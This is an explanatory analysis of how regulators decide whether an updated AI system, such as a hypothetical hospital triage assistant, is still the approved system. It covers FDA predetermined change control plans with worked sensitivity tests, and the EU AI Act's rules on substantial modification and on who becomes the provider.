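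If the system is defined by its line of descent, there is one model all year, unless the supplier moves to a new training run. Under a scheme like Regulation 156, the provider would register all 52 releases but change the identification number only for those that affected the approval, perhaps three or four times. The number of changes would depend entirely on someone's judgement about each release.

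The descent test applies here only to the language model inside the assistant, because no other part of the assistant comes from a pre-training run. The results for the six changes to the assistant are as follows.

| Change | Strict version identity | Descent from one training run |
|---|---|---|
| A: monthly retraining | New system every month | Same |
| B: lower urgency cut-off | New, if the list includes settings | Same |
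| C: supplier swaps the language model | New, if the supplier discloses the swap | New if the replacement comes from another training run, otherwise the same |
| D: six months of notes in memory | New with every note, if the list includes memory | Same |
| E: tool that books scans | New | Same |
| F: another firm recalibrates the risk score | Same | Same |

Strict identity gives the more useful answer for B and E, and for C when the supplier discloses the change. For A and D it constantly flags a change, although most monthly retraining and most notes will make little difference. The descent test misses B, D and E completely, and neither test detects F.

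### Where a version list helps

A version list is easy to make. A computer can hash even a large file quickly, and two parties who disagree about whether a file has changed can each repeat the calculation. No expert has to decide whether a difference is important. The provider can also search the lists after an incident. If a faulty filter caused harm at one hospital, the provider can find every other installation with the same filter, much as carmakers can limit a recall to certain software versions. A longer list is better for this purpose, and having many distinct systems is not a problem because nobody has to reassess each one.

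Descent can also help trace faults, because models from one training run may share flaws even when none of their files match. If the supplier finds that its original training data contained wrong drug doses, it should warn the customers of every model developed from that run. A search for matching file hashes would miss the customers who had trained the model further.

The version list is much weaker as the only test for approvals. It flags harmless changes, and if each flag required a new assessment, a sensible provider would save up its corrections and release them together. Hospitals would then wait longer for known faults to be fixed. The list also misses harmful changes outside it. Adding memory, settings and outside data would catch more of these, but each addition would also flag more harmless changes. In F, the other vendor's recalibration might still not appear in any file that the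 triage provider can read.

Regulation 156 deals with much of this by requiring the manufacturer to assess each update instead of treating every mismatch as a new vehicle. It also requires a process for identifying how an updated system interacts with others. These interactions are easier to identify in a car, where one manufacturer is responsible for the whole vehicle, than in CERRE's surgical pathway, which links systems from four vendors. The carmaker can also refer to parameters that the regulations for steering or braking already define. Nobody has defined such parameters for a language model that sorts patients, so the triage provider would have to agree with its regulator on which changes matter before it could classify its weekly releases in the same way.

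## Approving a range of change in advance: the US medical device model

A provider and a regulator can also agree in advance on which changes matter. The provider lists the changes it expects to make, describes how it will make them and names the tests that each new version must pass. The regulator approves this plan together with the system. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes the PCCP as the most developed model outside the EU. EU law exempts changes the provider planned at the first assessment but does not specify how detailed the plan must be.

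The PCCP relies on an envelope-based definition. The system now running is the approved system if and only if every change since the approval meets three conditions:

- The change is of a kind on the approved list.
- The provider made it by the approved method.
- The resulting version passed the approved tests.

Under this definition, how a version was produced matters as well as what it contains. Suppose the triage provider releases a retrained model without testing it, and it passes testing a month later. The file hasn't changed, so a version list would show the same system throughout, but for that month the hospitals were running a model outside the approval. Two hospitals can also run different files and both have the approved system, if each file came from the baseline through permitted steps.

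### Limits on changes, conditions and performance

An envelope can limit what the provider changes, the conditions in which the system runs, or the results it must achieve.

| Limit on | Example for the triage assistant | What this limit misses on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | The provider may retrain the model on new records of the same kind, but may not add tools | A permitted retraining that makes the assistant worse |
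| Operating conditions | Adult patients, listed models of monitor, and version 3 of the other firm's risk score | A faulty update to the assistant itself |
| Performance | Every version must find at least 90% of urgent patients | Any harm that the tests don't measure |

The provider can use its own records to check whether changes stay within their limits, and its own laboratory to check performance. It needs information from hospitals and other vendors to check operating conditions, so a breach of those conditions is the easiest to overlook. A PCCP mainly limits changes and performance. Most operating conditions come from the device's authorised use, which specifies the patients and the setting.

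### From locked algorithms to planned updates

The PCCP is an exception to an older rule that a manufacturer must return to the FDA before making a significant change. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed one, called the predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA). Lower-risk devices that have no predicate can use a third route, De Novo.

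After a 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer must file again before making a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The threshold is lower for a PMA device, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a filing unless an exception applies. In both cases the manufacturer can make smaller changes without asking first, as long as it documents them.

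This rule works well enough for a locked algorithm, which Healthcare Dive defines as one that cannot adapt or change over time. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning after release, and *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that it could therefore diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. Even a provider that retrained its triage assistant by hand every month might have to file twelve submissions a year.

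The FDA proposed change control plans in an April 2019 discussion paper, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* presents them as a response to these repeated filings. In December 2022 Congress put the idea into law by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which a change that is consistent with an authorised plan needs no further submission. Unlike the statute, the FDA's guidance on these plans is not binding. The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and another edition in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the August edition also explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

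Few devices have become fully adaptive. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on overseeing medical AI after sale, manufacturers generally still lock their devices after authorisation, and even a change inside an authorised plan goes through controlled validation. So far, the plans have mainly made it easier to replace one locked version with another.

### What the plan contains

The 2024 and 2025 editions of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* both recommend a plan with three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. A plan is optional and covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission.

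**Description of modifications.** In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommends that the plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer gives the reason for each change and says how often it expects to make updates. It also states whether each change will be automatic or involve a person, and whether it will be the same on every device (global) or differ by site or patient (local). For a local change, the plan describes the conditions that justify it.

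In the triage example, monthly retraining is manual and global if an engineer approves each model and every hospital receives it. Memory is automatic and local, which makes it much harder to review. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes but regards them as more complex, and it suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the 2024 edition, officials urged manufacturers to consult the agency before proposing automatic or local changes.

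The FDA gives three types of change that may be eligible:

- improvements in measured performance from retraining on new data, if the patients and the type of input signal stay within the original range
- new sources of the same input, such as another make of scanner, a limited number of new inputs, such as the patient's age, and compatibility with new hardware or operating systems
- some changes in use, such as a claim for a particular group of patients within the original population, once the manufacturer has enough data on that group

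A planned change can't alter the device's intended use. It should normally also stay within the indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients the device is for. Al-Faruque (2024), in *FDA official discusses use cases, limits for device PCCPs*, reports that Jessica Paulsen of the FDA described the same limit. The FDA allows some exceptions, such as a change to the indications that adds a compatible device.

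The **modification protocol** describes how the manufacturer will carry out each change, under four headings. Data management covers where new records come from, how the manufacturer determines the correct answer for each case, and how it keeps test data away from the developers. Retraining practices cover which parts of the model can change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or observed drift. Performance evaluation covers the measures, statistical tests and pass marks. Update procedures cover installation, notices to users and monitoring after release.

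Reusing test data is a particular problem when a model is retrained often. If the triage provider tests each new model on the same patients every month, its developers gradually learn what those patients are like, and the test becomes easier to pass without the model getting better. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers that plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

**Impact assessment.** For each planned change, the manufacturer compares the unmodified device with a version that includes only that change, and weighs the benefits and risks. It then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. The triage assistant might work well after retraining alone, or with a new brand of heart monitor alone, but perform badly with both changes.

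The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and its authorisation letter cites the plan by title and version number. If the plan still has defects at the end of the review, the FDA can authorise the device without it once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. An authorised plan counts as one of the device's "technological characteristics", so the changes it allows are legally part of what the FDA authorised.

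### One month's retraining

Suppose the FDA has authorised the triage assistant with a plan for monthly retraining. The main measure is sensitivity, the share of truly urgent patients whom the assistant scores as urgent. The plan sets two criteria:

- The lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for overall sensitivity must be at least 0.90.
- Sensitivity may not fall by more than 2 percentage points in any age group, compared with the version the FDA authorised.

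This month the provider tests the authorised version and the retrained model on the same 2,000 urgent patients.

| Age group | Urgent patients | Found by authorised version | Found by retrained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 600 | 558 (93%) | 570 (95%) | +2 points |
| 50 to 80 | 1,000 | 930 (93%) | 960 (96%) | +3 points |
| Over 80 | 400 | 368 (92%) | 356 (89%) | −3 points |
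| All | 2,000 | 1,856 (92.8%) | 1,886 (94.3%) | +1.5 points |

The lower confidence limit for overall sensitivity is:

0.943 − 1.96 × √(0.943 × 0.057 / 2,000) ≈ 0.933

The retrained model easily meets the overall criterion but fails on patients over 80, so the provider may not release it. The hospitals keep their current version, although the new model would have found 30 more urgent patients in this test. The FDA wants the protocol to commit the manufacturer to recording the failure and not implementing the modification if it fails its criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure. The manufacturer may repeat the test if an analysis of the cause shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan, for example because a server crashed.

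The provider might want to use the new model for younger patients and the old one for those over 80. That could be a sensible design, but combining models is not on the list of approved changes, so it would probably need a new submission. The provider could also ask the FDA to accept the loss among older patients in return for the larger gain among the others. The plan does not settle whether that trade-off is acceptable, but the provider cannot decide it alone.

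The loss may be partly due to chance. Suppose that, of the 400 patients over 80, the retrained model misses 20 that the authorised version found and finds 8 that the authorised version missed. The 95% confidence interval for the loss then runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 points, so the true loss could be below 2 points. The model still fails, because the criterion uses the measured loss.

A stricter plan could require the whole confidence interval to stay below a 2-point loss. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and the FDA uses one in its example of an intensive-care monitor. With only 400 patients over 80, a model that had not become worse could still fail. If the 28 disagreements split evenly, the measured loss is zero, but the interval's upper limit is still 1.96 × √28 / 400, or 2.6 points. To pass with the same rate of disagreement, the provider would need about 670 urgent patients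 over 80, and it would need new ones regularly to avoid testing on familiar cases.

The two criteria also don't limit false alarms. A model that scored every patient as urgent would have perfect sensitivity at every age but be useless for triage. A proper plan would include such a limit, and the FDA asks manufacturers how they will check that a gain in one measure doesn't cause an unacceptable loss in another.

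*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity endpoints originally set for the device, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. Before release, the developers also had to show that the update was non-inferior to the prior version in subgroups. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. Comparing with the original can reveal small permitted losses that have added up over several updates.

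### Labels, departures and amendments

The FDA recommends that manufacturers state on the label that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that users know an update may change its performance, inputs or use. As the manufacturer makes changes, it should add a description of each one, the supporting data and the device's current performance. It should leave out changes that are not yet in the available version. If a device must carry a unique device identifier (a code on the label), each new version or model needs a new identifier. A retrained triage assistant could therefore have a new identifier and still be the same authorised device.

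If a manufacturer wants to make a significant change that is not on the list, the older rule applies and it will probably need a new submission. It will probably also need one if the change is on the list but it departs from the protocol, because every change on the list is significant enough to need a submission otherwise. The FDA treats a manufacturer as deviating from the plan if it doesn't or can't follow it, but a manufacturer can skip a planned change without deviating. A deviation generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", so shipping it across state lines is illegal and the FDA can seek seizure or an injunction.

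The FDA's example of an intensive-care monitor shows how an improvement can fall outside a plan. The monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin. If the retrained model meets these criteria, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA. In another scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to add this to the indications for use. This change requires a new submission because the plan had no method for testing predictions.

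Amending the plan generally requires a new submission as well. The FDA intends to concentrate on what has changed, and recommends that the manufacturer supply a summary of the changes and, if practicable, a marked-up copy. A "special 510(k)" may be enough if there are well-established methods for evaluating the amendment. The FDA doesn't intend to re-examine earlier changes made under the plan, but it needs a summary of them to understand the current device. The FDA webinar explained that the agency authorises a plan for a particular version of the device, so a manufacturer that makes a significant unplanned change must submit a plan again if it wants one for the modified device.

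A competitor that uses the triage assistant as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised, even if every hospital has spent two years using a version improved under the plan. The improved version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### How many devices have a plan

Plans are still uncommon. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. The search found plans for 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4%, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The public record listed the planned modifications for 90% of the plans and described a protocol for 83%. For 72%, it covered all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a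 protocol, a way of notifying users and an impact assessment.

Another peer-reviewed count is hard to reconcile with this one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7%. A preprint, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, counts 22 radiology AI devices with plans that the FDA cleared in 2025. These add up to 50 devices, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years, so the studies can't all be counting the same way. Inconsistent FDA records may be partly responsible, since the radiology preprint found discrepancies between the FDA's database and the individual device summaries for 9 of its 34 devices with plans. The share of devices with plans is probably small on any count, but the exact figure is uncertain.

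Most of the planned modifications in the radiology review involved retraining on new data, optimising the algorithm or adding compatibility with more equipment. None of the public summaries included continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. Such provisions may exist in the confidential files, but a hospital that hasn't seen them can't rely on them.

According to the same review, the FDA recently refused a petition to exempt computer-aided detection devices, which mark suspicious areas on medical images, from 510(k) review, and reaffirmed PCCPs as its preferred way to handle later changes. The 2025 guidance gives no general permission for continuous learning, and *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan isn't blanket approval of autonomous learning or unrestricted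 replacement of the model. Policy on generative AI devices seems to be at an earlier stage. The software vendor IntuitionLabs advertises a 2026 guide to an FDA discussion paper on these devices, and PCCPs took more than five years to go from discussion paper to final guidance.

### Wide envelopes and unforeseen changes

Manufacturers have a reason to ask for a wide envelope, because each change inside it saves them a submission. But a wider envelope takes more work to obtain, since each change on the list needs its own tests and pass marks. The FDA can also refuse the plan while still authorising the device. The low counts give little sign that manufacturers are using plans to escape review on a large scale. Dabek and colleagues suspect that unidentified barriers are keeping many manufacturers from using plans at all.

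The secrecy of the plans is a more serious concern. Manufacturers can keep trade secrets out of the public summaries, and in the radiology review those summaries scored 5 out of 8 on average, with some at 0. If a summary mentions only "algorithm optimisation", a hospital can't tell whether the manufacturer may adjust a few parameters or rebuild the model, even if the FDA has set a narrow limit.

Another objection is that providers can't list changes they haven't foreseen. This matters little for deliberate changes, because the older rule still applies to anything not on the list, so a provider that thinks of a new feature after authorisation can submit it in the usual way. The objection is stronger when a listed change has an unexpected effect. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer happened to notice that its monitor could now predict instability. A retrained language model might just as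 easily become worse at something that none of the approved tests measure.

The objection is strongest for changes in the system's surroundings, because nobody submits those for testing. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor their devices after release, and a plan can make drift a trigger for retraining. But *AEGIS* finds that current frameworks have no systematic response to drift, and notes that gradual degradation isn't reportable to the FDA's adverse event database. A triage assistant could slowly get worse without any change that the plan requires the provider to assess.

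### The six changes under an envelope

These verdicts assume that the triage assistant has a narrow plan of the kind the FDA recommends.

| Change | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A: monthly retraining | Same | The plan lists retraining, and the provider releases only models that pass |
| B: lower urgency cut-off | Same within a tested range, otherwise outside the approval | Whether the FDA authorised the device with an adjustable cut-off |
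| C: supplier swaps the language model | Outside the approval in most cases | The provider must have listed the replacement and tested it before release |
| D: six months of notes in memory | Outside the approval, unless the authorisation covers memory | Whether the tests included a realistic store of notes |
| E: tool that books scans | Outside the approval | The assistant gains a function the plan doesn't cover |
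| F: another firm recalibrates the risk score | Same, unless the envelope specifies the version of the score | Whether there is a limit on operating conditions |

This gives a much better answer for A than strict version identity does, because the hospital can use each month's model without a new assessment and the provider must hold back the one that fails older patients. The answer for C depends on the supplier as well as the provider. A plan might allow a move to a named successor model after full testing. But if the supplier swaps the model without notice, the provider can't test the new one before patients encounter it, and the assistant is outside the envelope even if the new model is better. To rely on its plan, a provider therefore needs a contract that fixes the model version or guarantees notice.

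Whether storing a note in D counts as a modification is debatable. If the FDA authorised an assistant with memory, storing notes is part of its normal operation. However, tests with an empty memory provide little evidence about how it will perform with six months of notes. The plan could limit what the assistant may store, prevent notes about one patient from affecting another's score, and require monthly tests with a copy of each hospital's memory.

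For F, the provider could program the assistant to check the version label on every incoming risk score and alert staff when the label changes. This would work only if the other firm updated the label when it recalibrated its system. Otherwise, the provider would have to notice the change in the assistant's results.

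## Substantial modification in EU law: when an approved system becomes a new one

The EU's AI Act also exempts changes that a provider planned in advance, but unlike the FDA, it does not always require an outside body to review the plan first. A change outside the plan may be a substantial modification. If it is, the system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment.

Providers don't have to comply with these rules yet. The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets two starting dates for the high-risk duties. These are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, and 2 August 2028 for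 AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A triage assistant may belong to both groups, so a cautious provider would prepare for the earlier date.

The Omnibus left the definition of substantial modification unchanged. In June 2026 CERRE still described the Commission's guidelines on the subject as forthcoming. The Omnibus sets 2027 deadlines for other guidance, including guidance on monitoring after sale, but sets no deadline for these guidelines.

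### The definition, clause by clause

The definition is in Article 3(23), which Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, quote in full. A substantial modification has to meet three conditions:

- Someone changes the AI system after it has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
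- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The first condition seems to exclude change F, where another firm recalibrates the risk score and nobody touches the assistant. Settings are harder to classify. A hospital that lowers the urgency cut-off alters how the assistant treats patients, but it could argue that it is using the system rather than changing it, because the provider built that control into the product.

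When a provider tries an update on a random share of users, it can also be unclear whether the change has reached the market. CERRE notes that such a trial could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It separately allows regulated real-world tests of high-risk systems, but these require the informed consent of the people involved, which would be hard to obtain in an emergency department.

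Most of the uncertainty comes from the requirement that compliance "is affected". It seems too narrow to read this as covering only changes after which the system no longer meets a requirement, because such a system needs repair first, and a new assessment would only confirm the breach. CERRE's broader reading includes changes after which the system meets a requirement to a different degree, so that its risks change. Taken literally, that could include improvements. For example, a triage model that finds 95% of urgent patients instead of 93% meets the accuracy requirement to a different degree.

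The European Commission's *Recital 128*, in the preamble, goes further than the definition. A change counts if it "may affect" compliance, and the examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture, neither of which would necessarily alter any patient's score. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. A provider could therefore argue for the stricter wording in the definition, though relying on that argument before a court has ruled would be risky.

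The choice of reading matters less when one group clearly does worse after a change. The retrained triage model in the FDA example found more urgent patients overall but fewer of those over 80. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to include the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends it to be used. A provider that released this model without having planned for such a result would struggle to argue that the change did not affect compliance.

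A change can also be substantial because it modifies the intended purpose, even if the software stays the same. CERRE considers it safe to assume that a move from one listed high-risk use to another is substantial, but finds an expansion within one listed use more ambiguous. Suppose the provider assessed the triage assistant for adults and a hospital starts using it for children. The use is still emergency triage, but the intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, so a regulator would have good grounds to treat this as a new purpose.

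### What a provider can foresee about learning

Article 43(4) has a special rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

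Monthly retraining by engineers (change A) is not automatic in that sense, so the triage provider would rely on the general definition, which excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned. The paperwork would be much the same, since the section of Annex IV on pre-determined changes applies to any system that has them. The provider must describe the changes in detail, along with the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant, and include dated and signed test reports covering the changes. Unlike the FDA's guidance, Annex IV does not specifically require the provider to state what will trigger retraining or what pass mark each planned change must meet.

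It is also unclear how precisely the provider has to foresee the result. In an external study on general-purpose models for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that with deep learning there is generally no guarantee that anyone can anticipate the changes before seeing the new data. A provider could in theory prove a limit on how far a given amount of further training can shift a model's behaviour, but Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for doing this and doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

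A workable reading of "foreseen" requires the provider to define the kind of change and the limits on its results, and to have a method that keeps every version within those limits. Annex IV supports this reading by requiring technical solutions for continuous compliance, and CERRE likewise holds that learning must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. A stricter reading, under which the provider must have predicted the exact result, would disqualify almost every learning system and make Article 43(4) nearly useless. If the provider only had to expect that the system would learn, one vague sentence in the documentation could exempt every later change.

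For monthly releases, the provider can meet this standard by testing each model before release. It doesn't know what next month's model will be like, but it can promise that a model that fails will not reach a hospital. A rehearsal before the first sale is much weaker evidence. Suppose the provider replays old records, retrains the model twelve times in sequence, and every version passes. If each update has the same independent chance p of failing, the probability of twelve passes is (1 − p)¹². This stays at or above 5% as long as p is no more than:

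1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

So twelve passes cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a failure rate of about one update in five. To rule out a rate above one in twenty, the provider would need 59 passes in a row, or nearly five years of monthly updates. An outbreak unlike anything in the old records could still produce a model that fails.

Testing before release doesn't work for memory (change D), because the stored notes can change between one patient and the next. The provider would need a limit that operates while the assistant is in use. For example, the assistant could score each patient twice, with and without the stored notes, and alert a nurse if the two scores differ by more than a set amount. The provider could describe and test this limit in the initial assessment without knowing what any hospital's notes would contain.

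### What a new assessment involves

The Future of Life Institute's text of Article 43 gives two assessment procedures. In one, internal control, the provider checks its own system. The other covers the provider's quality management and technical documentation and involves a notified body, an independent organisation designated to carry out such assessments. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, internal control generally applies to every Annex III area except biometrics.

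The provider of a stand-alone triage assistant would therefore write its own list of planned changes, assess it, and later decide whether an update was on it. No outside body would have to agree beforehand, so the provider might not have to defend its list until after an incident. If the assistant is also a medical device, the Omnibus confirms that the provider must follow the device procedure, which may involve a notified body.

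A new assessment after a substantial modification can reuse some existing evidence. CERRE reports that, under the Commission's non-binding "Blue Guide" to EU product rules, manufacturers must update the technical documentation for aspects the modification affects, but need not repeat tests or produce new documents for the rest.

With a language model, it can be difficult to tell which aspects a change leaves unaffected. When the triage assistant gains a tool that books scans (change E), the provider has to examine the tool's permissions and how a nurse can stop a booking. The old tests of urgency scores may also no longer hold, even though the provider didn't retrain the model, because the model reads the tool's description together with its other instructions, and the extra text can alter its answers. The provider should repeat at least a sample of the scoring tests before reusing the other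 results.

### When the hospital becomes the provider

The firm that originally sold the system is not always responsible for the new assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently
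- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

If a hospital's own engineers connect the scan-booking tool, and this is a substantial modification, the hospital takes over the provider's duties for the modified assistant, including the conformity assessment. The original provider is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system", but presumably remains the provider for the other eleven hospitals, since nobody has modified their installations. For this purpose, the Act seems to treat each installation as a separate system, even if they share the same files and product name.

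The hospital would then have to document a model it didn't build and may not be able to inspect. The original provider therefore has to cooperate, and the Omnibus made this duty more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. The Omnibus also added breaches of this duty to the infringements that can lead to fines.

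These additions partly meet the request in CERRE's June paper for guidance on the documents and access a new provider could expect. There is less guidance on trade secrets. Article 25 states only that the duty to cooperate doesn't remove the need to protect them, so the original provider and the hospital could still disagree about how much of the model the hospital may see.

The original provider has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". That exception suits companies that sell general chat assistants. The triage provider would find it hard to use, because its assistant is already high-risk when sold.

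A company that builds on a general chat assistant can also become a provider. In one of CERRE's examples, a company uses a licensed chat system to build a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if the chat system hasn't changed. The position is less clear when staff gradually find new uses for a general assistant. Employees in a personnel department might ask it to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates, while still ranking them by hand. A nurse might paste in two patients' notes and ask which case is more urgent. If this were enough to change the purpose, many employers and hospitals would become providers without having decided to.

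Article 25 also requires the triage provider and its model supplier to have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The article doesn't mention notice of a model swap (change C), so the provider would have to ask for it. The requirement doesn't apply to firms that publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

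### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) has a separate rule for high-risk systems that are on the market before the new duties begin. The Act applies to their providers and deployers only if the systems undergo "significant changes in their designs" after the duties begin. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the designs do not change. This deadline may cover a triage assistant if a public hospital counts as a public authority.

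Suppose the triage provider sells its first assistant in November 2027, and the December date applies to it. Under a recital in the Omnibus, that one sale covers later sales of the same "type and model". The provider could sell more of these assistants in 2029 without a conformity assessment under the AI Act, as long as the design stays the same. Ferrario found no test in the Act for whether two stand-alone systems are the same at a given time. The recital now relies on such a test for one narrow purpose, but it doesn't explain what makes two AI systems the same type and model.

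The threshold for losing the exemption is also uncertain. The European Commission's *Recital 177* treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification and includes changes in intended purpose as well as design, while Article 111(2) mentions only design. The new recital is inconsistent too, because it first requires the design to remain "unchanged" and then refers to "any significant change".

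Treating the two tests as equivalent creates a further problem. Under Article 3(23), a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned it in the initial conformity assessment. A stand-alone system sold before the deadline may never have had such an assessment, so if its provider retrains it every month, there may be no document that covers the retraining. A strict authority could then decide that the first retraining that affects compliance ends the system's exemption. A more lenient one might accept a plan in the provider's pre-deadline records.

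This gives some providers a reason to keep an old design unchanged, even when an update would help patients, and to sell at least one unit before the deadline.

### Related tests for machinery and connected products

The AI Act's test for substantial modification derives from broader EU product law, in which several rules use the same term. CERRE compares the AI Act with the Blue Guide, the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for products with digital elements.

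| Rule | What makes a change substantial | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | An unforeseen change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Blue Guide | An unforeseen change modifies the product's original performance, purpose or type, and alters the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk | Non-binding guidance |
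| Machinery Regulation | Similar to the Blue Guide | Binding, applies from January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A change after sale affects compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or modifies the intended purpose | Binding, with draft Commission guidance on software updates |

The Blue Guide's test also requires that someone make the modified product available or put it into service. Under CERRE's rule of thumb, a change is substantial if the first risk assessment did not cover it, it adds a hazard or makes the product riskier, and the product needs further safeguards as a result.

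The same improvement could therefore be a substantial modification under the AI Act but not under the Blue Guide. Suppose retraining helps the triage assistant find more urgent patients in every age group without more false alarms. The change creates no new hazard and raises no risk, so it wouldn't be substantial under the Blue Guide. But under the literal wording of the AI Act, an authority could argue that an unplanned improvement affected compliance. That would be a strange reason to require a new assessment, and the Commission could rule it out in its guidelines.

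The Blue Guide allows manufacturers to treat software updates and repairs as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Under the draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an update is substantial if it introduces new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Relevant factors include whether the update creates new threat vectors, enables new attack scenarios, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The Commission also gives worked examples of both routine and substantial updates.

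By these factors, a patch that fixes a security flaw in a recruitment tool would normally be routine. An update that let applicants upload files through a new web page would give attackers another way in, so it would probably be substantial unless the manufacturer had already considered uploads in its risk assessment.

The Omnibus links this test to the AI Act. A high-risk system covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the former's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the relevant conditions of the latter. If an update causes the system to stop meeting those conditions, the provider can no longer rely on them to satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

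Under the Omnibus, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machines such as industrial robots. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect a list of AI Act articles that includes those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but not Article 43(4). A manufacturer of a robot that learns may therefore have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's own test for substantial modification.

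### CERRE's recruitment tool and its proposed criteria

CERRE applies the AI Act's test to a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. The vendor assessed it for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department later uses it to consider existing employees for promotion and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records that the vendor never used in training or validation. It also adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. If the vendor didn't anticipate these changes in its original assessment, CERRE thinks they are likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

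CERRE considers four smaller changes more ambiguous. Three match changes A, B and C to the triage assistant. In the fourth, the retailer leaves the software unchanged but uses it for every job it advertises. These jobs all fall under the same listed use, recruitment. But a system assessed for ranking shop assistants may do badly with accountants, so the retailer would be unwise to assume that the old assessment covers them.

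The retailer can adjust the shortlist cut-off on a settings page, as in B, and raising it can widen the relative gap between men's and women's selection rates. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. At a cut-off of 70, the tool shortlists 200 men and 160 women, so women are selected at 80% of the rate for men. At a cut-off of 80, it shortlists 50 men and 30 women, and the figure falls to 60%.

CERRE suggests three criteria for deciding whether a change is likely to affect compliance:

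- New functions create new risks or increase existing ones.
- Changed behaviour or outputs significantly affect performance against functional requirements.
- Changed behaviour or outputs significantly affect other requirements, such as those on bias, robustness or interpretability.

The higher cut-off might well meet the last criterion. CERRE also wants the Commission to classify changes by where they occur (in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the organisation) and to publish lists of changes that usually do or don't count. It cites EU guidance on medical devices, which combines examples of significant and non-significant software changes with a decision flowchart.

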